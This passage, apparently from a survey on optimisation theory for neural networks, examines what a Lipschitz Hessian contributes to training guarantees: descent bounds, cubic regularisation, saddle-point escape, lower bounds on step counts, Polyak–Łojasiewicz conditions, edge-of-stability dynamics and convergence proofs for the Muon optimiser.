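| Hessian-trace bound of Zhang, Li and Ju | ρ in a ball | Assumed | 1/√n, plus a remainder that can dominate |
| Hardt and colleagues, convex | G and β | Assumed | (Sum of step sizes)/n |
| Hardt and colleagues, non-convex | G and β | Assumed | T^(βc/(1+βc))/n, with steps c/t |
| Kuzborskij and Lampert | G, β and ρ | Assumed | As above, with γ ≤ β in place of β |
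| Richards and Kuzborskij | κ₀ and κ₁, one hidden layer | Derived | 1/nᵃ at width n⁵ᵃ |
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | κ₀ and κ₁, one hidden layer | Derived | 1/n up to logarithms, at width log⁴ n |
| Clerico and colleagues | Hessian at visited weights, β near the path | Assumed, but measurable | B/n at zero training loss, otherwise √(B/n), with B the bracketed sum |
| Vardi and colleagues, spectral norm | Convergent power series for φ, one hidden layer | Derived | 1/√n at any width |
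| Vardi and colleagues, Frobenius norm | κ₀, one hidden layer | Derived | 1/√n up to logarithms, at any width |
| Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues | κ₀, with weight normalisation | Derived | √(L/n) at any width |

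## What Hessian smoothness buys in training guarantees

Many of the generalisation proofs above do not need ρ, and neither does the simplest proof about training. A finite β is enough to show that gradient descent reaches weights where the gradient is small. A finite ρ adds faster convergence rates and a guarantee about the curvature at the final weights, but these are useful only if √(ρε) is smaller than β, where ε is the gradient length at which training may stop.

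### One step of gradient descent

Write F for the training loss, g for its gradient at the weights w, and η for the step size. After a fraction t of the step from w to w − ηg, the gradient has changed by at most βtη‖g‖. Integrating along the step gives the descent inequality:

F(w − ηg) ≤ F(w) − η(1 − ηβ/2)‖g‖².

The loss therefore falls for any η below 2/β. The guaranteed fall is largest at η = 1/β, where it is ‖g‖²/(2β). While the gradient is longer than ε, each step of this size lowers the loss by more than ε²/(2β). If the starting loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by Δ, gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient has length ε or less within 2βΔ/ε² steps, however many weights the network has.

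The loss of the three-layer network from the section on depth has β at most 29, as long as the spectral norm of every weight matrix stays at or below 1. With β = 29, Δ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁴, the step count is 5.8 billion. Knowing β alone is not enough to improve the single-step inequality, because the function βw²/2 attains it exactly.

A small gradient is also a weak guarantee, because it does not rule out a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss curves downwards in some direction. The two-weight loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² has one at w₁ = w₂ = 0. Gradient descent that starts there never moves, although the loss is ½ and the curvature along (1, 1) is −1.

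### The cubic upper model

The Taylor bound from the opening section limits the error of a quadratic approximation to (ρ/6)‖h‖³ for a step h. Adding this term to the approximation therefore gives a function that never lies below the loss. Nesterov and Polyak (2006), in *Cubic regularization of Newton method and its global performance*, choose each step h to minimise

g·h + ½hᵀHh + (ρ/6)‖h‖³,

where H is the Hessian at the current weights. This function can have several local minima, but finding the lowest one reduces to a convex problem in a single variable.

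If the step has length r, three facts follow:

- The loss falls by at least ρr³/12.
- The gradient at the new weights has length at most ρr². At the minimum of the model, g + Hh has length ρr²/2, and the true gradient differs from it by at most another ρr²/2.
- No eigenvalue of the new Hessian lies below −(3/2)ρr. The minimum requires H to have no eigenvalue below −ρr/2, and the Hessian changes by at most ρr during the step.

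If the new gradient is still longer than ε, then r exceeds √(ε/ρ), and the loss has fallen by more than ε^(3/2)/(12√ρ). The method therefore needs at most 12√ρ·Δ/ε^(3/2) steps. If r is at most √(ε/ρ), the new gradient has length at most ε and the lowest curvature is at least −(3/2)√(ρε). This makes √(ρε) the natural scale for negative curvature once the gradient has length ε.

This method moves away from the saddle of the two-weight loss. The Hessian's Lipschitz constant on the ball of radius 1 is ρ = 3, so the cubic step has length 2/3 along (1, 1). The step is guaranteed to reduce the loss by at least 0.074, and it actually reduces it by 0.198, from 0.5 to 0.302.

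With the bound ρ = 384 for the loss of the three-layer network, the step count is 2.4 × 10⁸, about 25 times lower than for gradient descent. But each step needs the full Hessian, which has 900 million entries for 30,000 weights. Computing it takes about 30,000 Hessian-vector products, each requiring roughly as much computation as a gradient, so the total computation is much higher than for gradient descent. The method does not require ρ in advance. Nesterov and Polyak replace it with a trial value and accept the step if the loss at the new weights is no higher than the model's minimum, so a loose worst-case ρ need not slow the algorithm itself.

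### Escaping saddle points with gradients alone

Gradient descent can also leave saddle points without computing a Hessian. If it starts from a random point and converges, it almost surely avoids saddles where the curvature is negative in some direction. But the 2017 paper *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* shows that the escape can take exponentially long, so gradient descent may need more than a random starting point to escape quickly.

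Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, fix this by adding a little noise. When the gradient becomes short, their algorithm moves the weights to a random point in a small ball around them and continues with ordinary gradient steps. If the loss has not fallen by a set amount after a set number of steps, it returns the weights from before the noise. With high probability these form a second-order stationary point, meaning that

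‖g‖ ≤ ε and λ_min(H) ≥ −√(ρε),

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue.

A rough calculation shows what ρ contributes. Suppose the curvature in some direction is −√(ρε). With steps of size about 1/β, a displacement in that direction grows by a factor of 1 + √(ρε)/β per step. After about β/√(ρε) steps, times a logarithm, it reaches a length of √(ε/ρ). The Hessian can change by only about √(ρε) over that distance, so moving in that direction still lowers the loss, by about √(ε³/ρ). Ignoring the logarithm, this is about ε²/β per step, the same as for gradient descent with a gradient of length ε. Because ρ cancels, the bound on the total number of steps is βΔ/ε² times the fourth power of a logarithm.

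The proof must also show that the noise rarely lands where gradient descent stays stuck. Jin and colleagues compare two starting points that differ only along the direction of lowest curvature. The distance between them grows exponentially, so at least one escapes unless they began extremely close together. The stuck region is therefore a thin, curved sheet that fills very little of the ball from which the noise is drawn. The number of weights affects the bound on the number of steps only through a logarithmic factor.

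That logarithm is about 37 for the three-layer network with a failure probability of 0.01, and its fourth power is 1.8 million. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) extends the approach to stochastic gradients, with a step count of order ε⁻⁴ up to logarithmic factors.

Jin and colleagues also apply their theorem to approximating a symmetric matrix by UUᵀ, a problem related to the two-weight network. Here they can derive every constant. Where the spectral norm of U is below √Γ, they obtain β = 8Γ and ρ = 12√Γ. They show that gradient descent stays in such a region and that every local minimum is a global one. The number of steps in their bound grows with the fourth power of the matrix's condition number, so a condition number of 10 contributes a factor of 10,000. They suspect that this strong dependence comes from using one ρ for the whole region.

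### Network constants in the threshold

For a deep network, the guarantee on curvature is only as tight as the bound on ρ. The table uses ε = 10⁻⁴ and the three-layer network, for which all three constants are derived in earlier sections.

| Bound on ρ | What it bounds | Threshold √(ρε) | Largest ε with √(ρε) ≤ β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 177 | Third derivative of the output | 0.13 | 4.8 |
| 384 | Third derivative of the loss | 0.20 | 2.2 |
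| 2.9 × 10²⁸ | One layer's block, by the explicit formula G | 1.7 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁶ |

Since β is at most 29, no eigenvalue of the Hessian can lie below −29 anywhere in the region. A guarantee that none lies below −1.7 × 10¹² therefore adds no information. With G, the theorem adds information only when the gradient norm is less than 3 × 10⁻²⁶, far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic.

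The two smaller constants give real guarantees, but improving them takes many steps. To lower the threshold from 0.20 to 0.01 with ρ = 384, ε must fall to 2.6 × 10⁻⁷, which raises βΔ/ε² to about 4 × 10¹⁴ before any logarithmic factors.

Jin and colleagues' result for strict saddles depends on ρ in the same way. Suppose that wherever the gradient is shorter than θ, either the weights are near a local minimum or some curvature lies below −γ. The algorithm must then use ε = min(θ, γ²/ρ). When γ²/ρ is smaller, the step count grows like ρ², because the curvature threshold in the proof is fixed at −γ instead of loosening as ρ grows.

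The guarantee is stronger for wide networks near their initial weights. For the tanh network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units, fixed output weights and squared error, ρ was at most 0.043, so the threshold is 0.002. But the model Hessian alone is enough to show that curvature in that network can't be below −0.0077, so perturbed gradient descent improves a bound that was already good.

### Rates and lower bounds

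A lower bound on the number of steps means that for every algorithm of a given kind, there is some function in the class on which it needs at least that many steps. The table gives the known rates for finding a point where the gradient has length ε, without numerical constants. σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the stochastic gradient and the stochastic Hessian. The last column shows only the power of ε.

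| What the algorithm observes | Smoothness | Steps | Matching lower bound | Power of ε at 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | β | βΔ/ε² | Yes | 10⁸ |
| Exact gradients | β and ρ | √β·ρ^(1/4)·Δ/ε^(7/4) | Yes, in ε | 10⁷ |
| Exact gradients and Hessians | ρ | √ρ·Δ/ε^(3/2) | Yes | 10⁶ |
| Stochastic gradients | β | βσ₁²Δ/ε⁴ | Yes | 10¹⁶ |
| Stochastic gradients | β and ρ | √ρ·σ₁²Δ/ε^(7/2) | Yes, in ε | 10¹⁴ |
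| Stochastic gradients and Hessian-vector products | β and ρ | σ₁σ₂Δ/ε³ | Yes | 10¹² |

A finite ρ improves on the step count in the row that assumes only β if √(ρε) is below β, and not otherwise. This holds for both exact and stochastic gradients. The size of the gain depends on the ratio β/√(ρε), which is 148 for the three-layer network with ρ = 384. In the exact-gradient case, methods that use Hessians therefore reduce the step count by a factor of about 148, and methods that use only gradients reduce it by a factor of about 12, the square root of 148. If ρ is G instead of 384, there is no gain.

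Carmon and colleagues proved the lower bounds in the first and third rows. For the second row, an accelerated method had reached ε^(−7/4) steps, up to a logarithmic factor, by 2017, but *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) proved only that ε^(−12/7) steps are necessary. *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Zhou, 2026) closed the gap for deterministic methods, using a construction found with the help of ChatGPT. At ε = 10⁻⁴ the two powers differ by a factor of only 1.4, so the result matters more for theory than for step counts. *Matching Lower Bounds for Randomized First-Order Methods in Hessian-Lipschitz Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) addresses randomised methods.

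These bounds are for functions with very many variables. *Improved Complexity for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2024) gives a method that estimates the Hessian from gradients and needs of order p^(1/4)·ε^(−13/8) steps for p weights. This improves on the ε^(−7/4) bound only when p is below about ε^(−1/2), which is 100 weights at ε = 10⁻⁴.

For convex functions, a Lipschitz Hessian does not speed up gradient methods in the worst case. The hardest convex functions for these methods are quadratics, whose Hessians are constant, so ρ is already zero.

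### How plain gradient descent reaches the faster rate

For years, every method with the ε^(−7/4) rate used momentum or another addition to gradient descent. *Continuized Nesterov Momentum Achieves the $O(\varepsilon^{-7/4})$ Complexity in Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) is a recent example. *Gradient Descent Achieves $\mathcal{O}(\varepsilon^{-7/4})$ Convergence* (He and Jiang, 2026) showed that gradient descent alone reaches this rate if the step sizes are chosen well. He and Jiang developed the work with GPT-6.2 Astra and include a computer-checked proof in Lean.

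The descent inequality rules out a step longer than 2/β taken alone, but such a step does no harm in a sequence if earlier steps have already shrunk the parts of the gradient it would amplify. One of He and Jiang's sequences has step lengths of 1, 2, 1.17, 1, 6.83 and 1, in units of 1/β. On a quadratic, a sequence of order m steps can have a total length of order m²/β, and it lowers the loss about m times as much per step as ordinary gradient descent guarantees. Their example with m = 16 has a total length of 199/β over 30 steps.

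On other functions the Hessian changes as the weights move, and ρ limits how long a sequence can be. He and Jiang shorten steps where necessary so that the weights travel at most about εm²/β in one sequence. The Hessian then changes by at most about ρεm²/β² relative to β. The remaining steps can amplify the resulting errors by a factor of order m², so ρεm⁴/β² must stay bounded. The best m is therefore about (β²/(ρε))^(1/4). For the three-layer network this is 12, which the algorithm rounds down to a power of two, 8. With G, m is 1 and the algorithm reduces to ordinary gradient descent.

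### Noisy gradients

Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2020), in *Second-Order Information in Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, established the last row of the table. Their algorithm keeps a running estimate of the gradient. After a step s, it updates the estimate by adding Hessian-vector products at K points along the step, and ρ limits the error of this sum to ρ‖s‖²/(2K). The full bound on the number of queries is of order

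Δσ₁σ₂/ε³ + Δ√ρ·σ₁/ε^(5/2) + Δβ/ε².

For small ε, the first term dominates, and it contains neither β nor ρ. The second term is larger when √(ρε) > σ₂, so a constant like G would still dominate this bound at any realistic ε.

Arjevani and colleagues also prove that an algorithm still needs on the order of ε⁻³ queries even if derivatives of every order up to some finite limit are Lipschitz and it can observe noisy versions of all of them. With exact derivatives, however, each additional order improves the rate. The ε^(−7/2) entry comes from their lower bound for algorithms that use only stochastic gradients. The general theorem has σ₁² in that term, but the printed special case has σ₁.

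The advantage of a Lipschitz Hessian disappears if the algorithm may evaluate the same random batch at two weight vectors. Earlier methods then reach the ε⁻³ rate without assuming a finite ρ, although they need the stochastic gradients to be Lipschitz on average. Because evaluating a batch twice is easy in neural network training, worst-case rates give little reason to assume a Lipschitz Hessian in the setting closest to practice, at least for finding first-order stationary points.

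Arjevani and colleagues give an algorithm that finds second-order stationary points with no curvature below −γ using on the order of ε⁻³ + ε⁻²γ⁻² + γ⁻⁵ queries, up to logarithms. With γ = √(ρε), no term grows faster than ε⁻³ as ε shrinks, so ruling out strong negative curvature does not change the rate. The Hessian's Lipschitz constant ρ is essential here, because without it the Hessian at one point gives no information about the loss nearby.

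### Convergence through the model Hessian

All these rates count steps to a stationary point, which may have a high loss. To show that the loss itself falls towards its minimum, a proof needs a lower limit on the gradient as well as an upper limit on the curvature. Suppose that for some α > 0 the loss satisfies

F(w) − F* ≤ ‖g‖²/(2α),

where F* is the lowest loss in the region. This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. By the descent inequality, a step of size 1/β then removes at least a fraction α/β of the excess loss F(w) − F*, so the excess shrinks geometrically and the number of steps grows only like log(1/ε).

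Liu and colleagues connect this condition to the tangent kernel. Let F be half the mean squared error over n examples, and let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the n by n kernel matrix. Then ‖g‖² is at least (2λ/n)·F, so the condition holds with α = λ/n and F* = 0, provided λ stays positive throughout training. A small model Hessian is one way to ensure this. If its norm is at most h within distance R of the initial weights, √λ falls by at most √n·hR in that region. With h = 0.0077, R = 1 and n = 100, if √λ starts at 0.5, it stays above 0.42. Liu and colleagues stress that keeping λ away from zero is enough for convergence, even if the kernel changes a lot.

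Banerjee and colleagues replace the kernel condition with one on a single vector, the average ḡ of the output's gradients over the training examples. The loss of an over-parameterised network is flat in most directions, so it cannot be strongly convex. They ask for strong convexity only towards weights whose direction from the current ones makes an angle with ḡ or −ḡ whose cosine is at least q. For squared error, the curvature along a unit vector u in such a direction has two parts:

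- The Gauss-Newton part is twice the average of (g_i·u)², where g_i is the output's gradient on example i. This is at least 2(ḡ·u)², and so at least 2q²‖ḡ‖².
- The part containing the model Hessian is at worst −c/√m, where m is the width and c depends on the errors and the depth.

Restricted strong convexity therefore holds with α = 2q²‖ḡ‖² − c₂/√m, where c₂ also accounts for the change in the gradients between the two weight vectors. This requires α to be positive, which means ‖ḡ‖² must exceed c₂/(2q²√m).

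The constants are large, as they are in the Hessian bound itself. For the ten-layer tanh network with γ = 1 from the section on width, c₂ is at least about 22,000, while ‖ḡ‖² cannot exceed about 1. Even with q = 1, the theorem needs about 120 million units per layer. The geometric rate also depends on the share of the excess loss that moving to the best nearby point in the restricted set would remove. The theorem shows only that this share is positive, so it could shrink toward zero during training, and ruling that out requires an additional assumption.

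Banerjee and colleagues trained three-layer tanh networks on 512 images from each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, ‖ḡ‖ levelled off during training, and on all three datasets its minimum rose with width. These results support the claim that ‖ḡ‖² does not vanish, but they do not test the inequality with its actual constants. The learning rates were also chosen to keep training close to the tangent-kernel regime, so the runs provide little evidence about the larger region their theorem covers.

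Neither condition is necessary. If two training inputs are identical, the kernel matrix is singular, but ḡ need not be small. A tanh network without biases satisfies f(−x) = −f(x), so its gradients at x and −x are opposite. If every input appears together with its negative, ḡ is zero at any width and the kernel matrix is singular. If the labels in each pair are also opposite, the pair acts as a single example, and training can still succeed.

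Both proofs rely on a bound on the model Hessian over a region, so they don't need ρ. That bound requires κ₀ and κ₁ but not κ₂.

### Self-stabilisation

Every guarantee so far treats changes in the Hessian as an error to control. However, *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains how these changes keep training from diverging at the edge of stability, where the Hessian's top eigenvalue hovers near 2/η.

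Let S be the top eigenvalue of the Hessian and u its eigenvector. The gradient of S with respect to the weights, ∇S, is the third derivative of the loss with two of its three directions set to u. When the weights are displaced a distance x along u, the gradient of the loss contains an extra term, (x²/2)∇S. This term is the same at x and −x, so its effects add up over successive steps as the weights oscillate along u. At each step it moves the weights against ∇S, which lowers S.

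With y for the amount by which S exceeds 2/η, the process follows two equations:

x_new ≈ −(1 + ηy)x and y_new ≈ y + η(a − b·x²/2).

Here b is ‖∇S‖², and a = −g·∇S is the rate at which ordinary training raises the top eigenvalue. Damian and colleagues divide the cycle into four stages:

1. While x is small, y rises steadily.
2. Once y is positive, the swings grow exponentially.
3. When x exceeds √(2a/b), the cubic term outweighs the rise and y falls.
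4. Once y is negative, the swings shrink and the cycle can start again.

In the long run the swing settles near δ = √(2a/b), which adds about δ²/η to the loss.

The table shows the effect of the third derivative's size when η = 0.01, the gradient has length 0.1 and points directly against ∇S, and the first swing is δ/10. The continuous version of the two equations conserves a quantity that gives the range of S.

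| ‖∇S‖ | Settled swing δ | Added loss | Range of S in the first cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.2 | 194 to 206 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.02 | 181 to 219 |

If the third derivative is ten times larger, the added loss is ten times smaller, although S fluctuates more. The same increase makes the Taylor remainder bound ten times looser.

The theorem reflects this double role by assuming both that ρ is finite and that ‖∇S‖ is of the same order as ρ, which puts a lower bound on the third derivative. Beyond a Lipschitz Hessian, it requires a Lipschitz third derivative, with a constant of order at most ηρ². Further assumptions keep only one eigenvalue unstable and make the third derivative small in directions perpendicular to u.

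Under these conditions, gradient descent stays close to a path that minimises the loss subject to S ≤ 2/η. The loss falls along that path by an ordinary descent inequality, which explains why gradient descent's own loss can fall over long periods while rising at some steps. The guarantee holds for about 1/(η√a) steps, or about 10 in the second row of the table.

Damian and colleagues tested the predictions on a fully connected network and a convolutional network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and on a two-layer transformer trained on movie-review sentences. The predicted loss, top eigenvalue and distance from the constrained path closely followed the measured ones. The condition on the fourth derivative failed in some runs, especially with the logistic loss, and those runs needed a more general version of the equations. The theory assumes the steady rise of S, covers only full-batch training,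 and does not handle several unstable eigenvalues at once. The measured dynamics were much more erratic in that last case.

### What proofs about recent optimisers assume

Muon, an optimiser that now competes strongly with Adam, replaces each layer's momentum matrix with one that has the same singular vectors but all singular values equal to 1. It is often mentioned alongside second-order methods, but most of its convergence proofs use only β.

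*Improved Convergence Rates of Muon Optimizer for Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) gives a bound that depends on the starting loss, the gradient noise and β, but not on ρ. Its form follows from the descent inequality. An update with n singular values of 1 has Frobenius norm √n, so the quadratic term for a step of size η is βnη²/2. Without noise or momentum, the bound implies at most 2nβΔ/ε² steps, which is n times the bound for gradient descent. This guarantee is weak for a layer with n = 1,000, even though Muon trains quickly in practice.

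*On the Convergence of Muon and Beyond* (2025) assumes that the stochastic gradients are Lipschitz on average and have bounded variance. For a basic version of the method, it proves that the gradient norm falls like T^(−1/4) after T steps, matching SGD's ε⁻⁴ rate. It notes that both assumptions are idealisations that may fail during network training, and cites the edge of stability as evidence.

Muon needs some smoothness to converge. *Muon Does Not Converge on Convex Lipschitz Functions* (2026) uses the fact that on diagonal matrices Muon moves every entry by the same amount, according to the sign of its momentum. For example, take Muon without momentum and the loss 2|w₁ + w₂| + |w₁ − w₂|, where w₁ and w₂ are the diagonal entries. Both entries of the gradient have the sign of w₁ + w₂, so both weights always move together and w₁ − w₂ never changes. The loss therefore cannot fall below the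 starting value of |w₁ − w₂|. *Nonsmooth Optimization via Orthogonalized Momentum* (2026) proves that a failure of this kind exists for every constant momentum setting, and gives a modified method that converges.

*Optimal higher order convergence rates for the MUON optimizer* (2026) uses curvature more directly. It assumes that every eigenvalue of the Hessian at one point lies between r and χr, and studies convergence near that point. Its proof sets the momentum to ((√χ − 1)/(√χ + 1))². For χ = 100, the error near that point is then multiplied by about 0.82 per step, compared with 0.98 for gradient descent with the best constant step size.

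Methods that compute Hessians still rely on ρ. *Faster Newton Methods for Convex and Nonconvex Optimization in Gradient Complexity* (2025) calls a Lipschitz Hessian the standard assumption for second-order methods. It measures their computation in equivalent gradient evaluations because a Hessian takes far more computation than a gradient.
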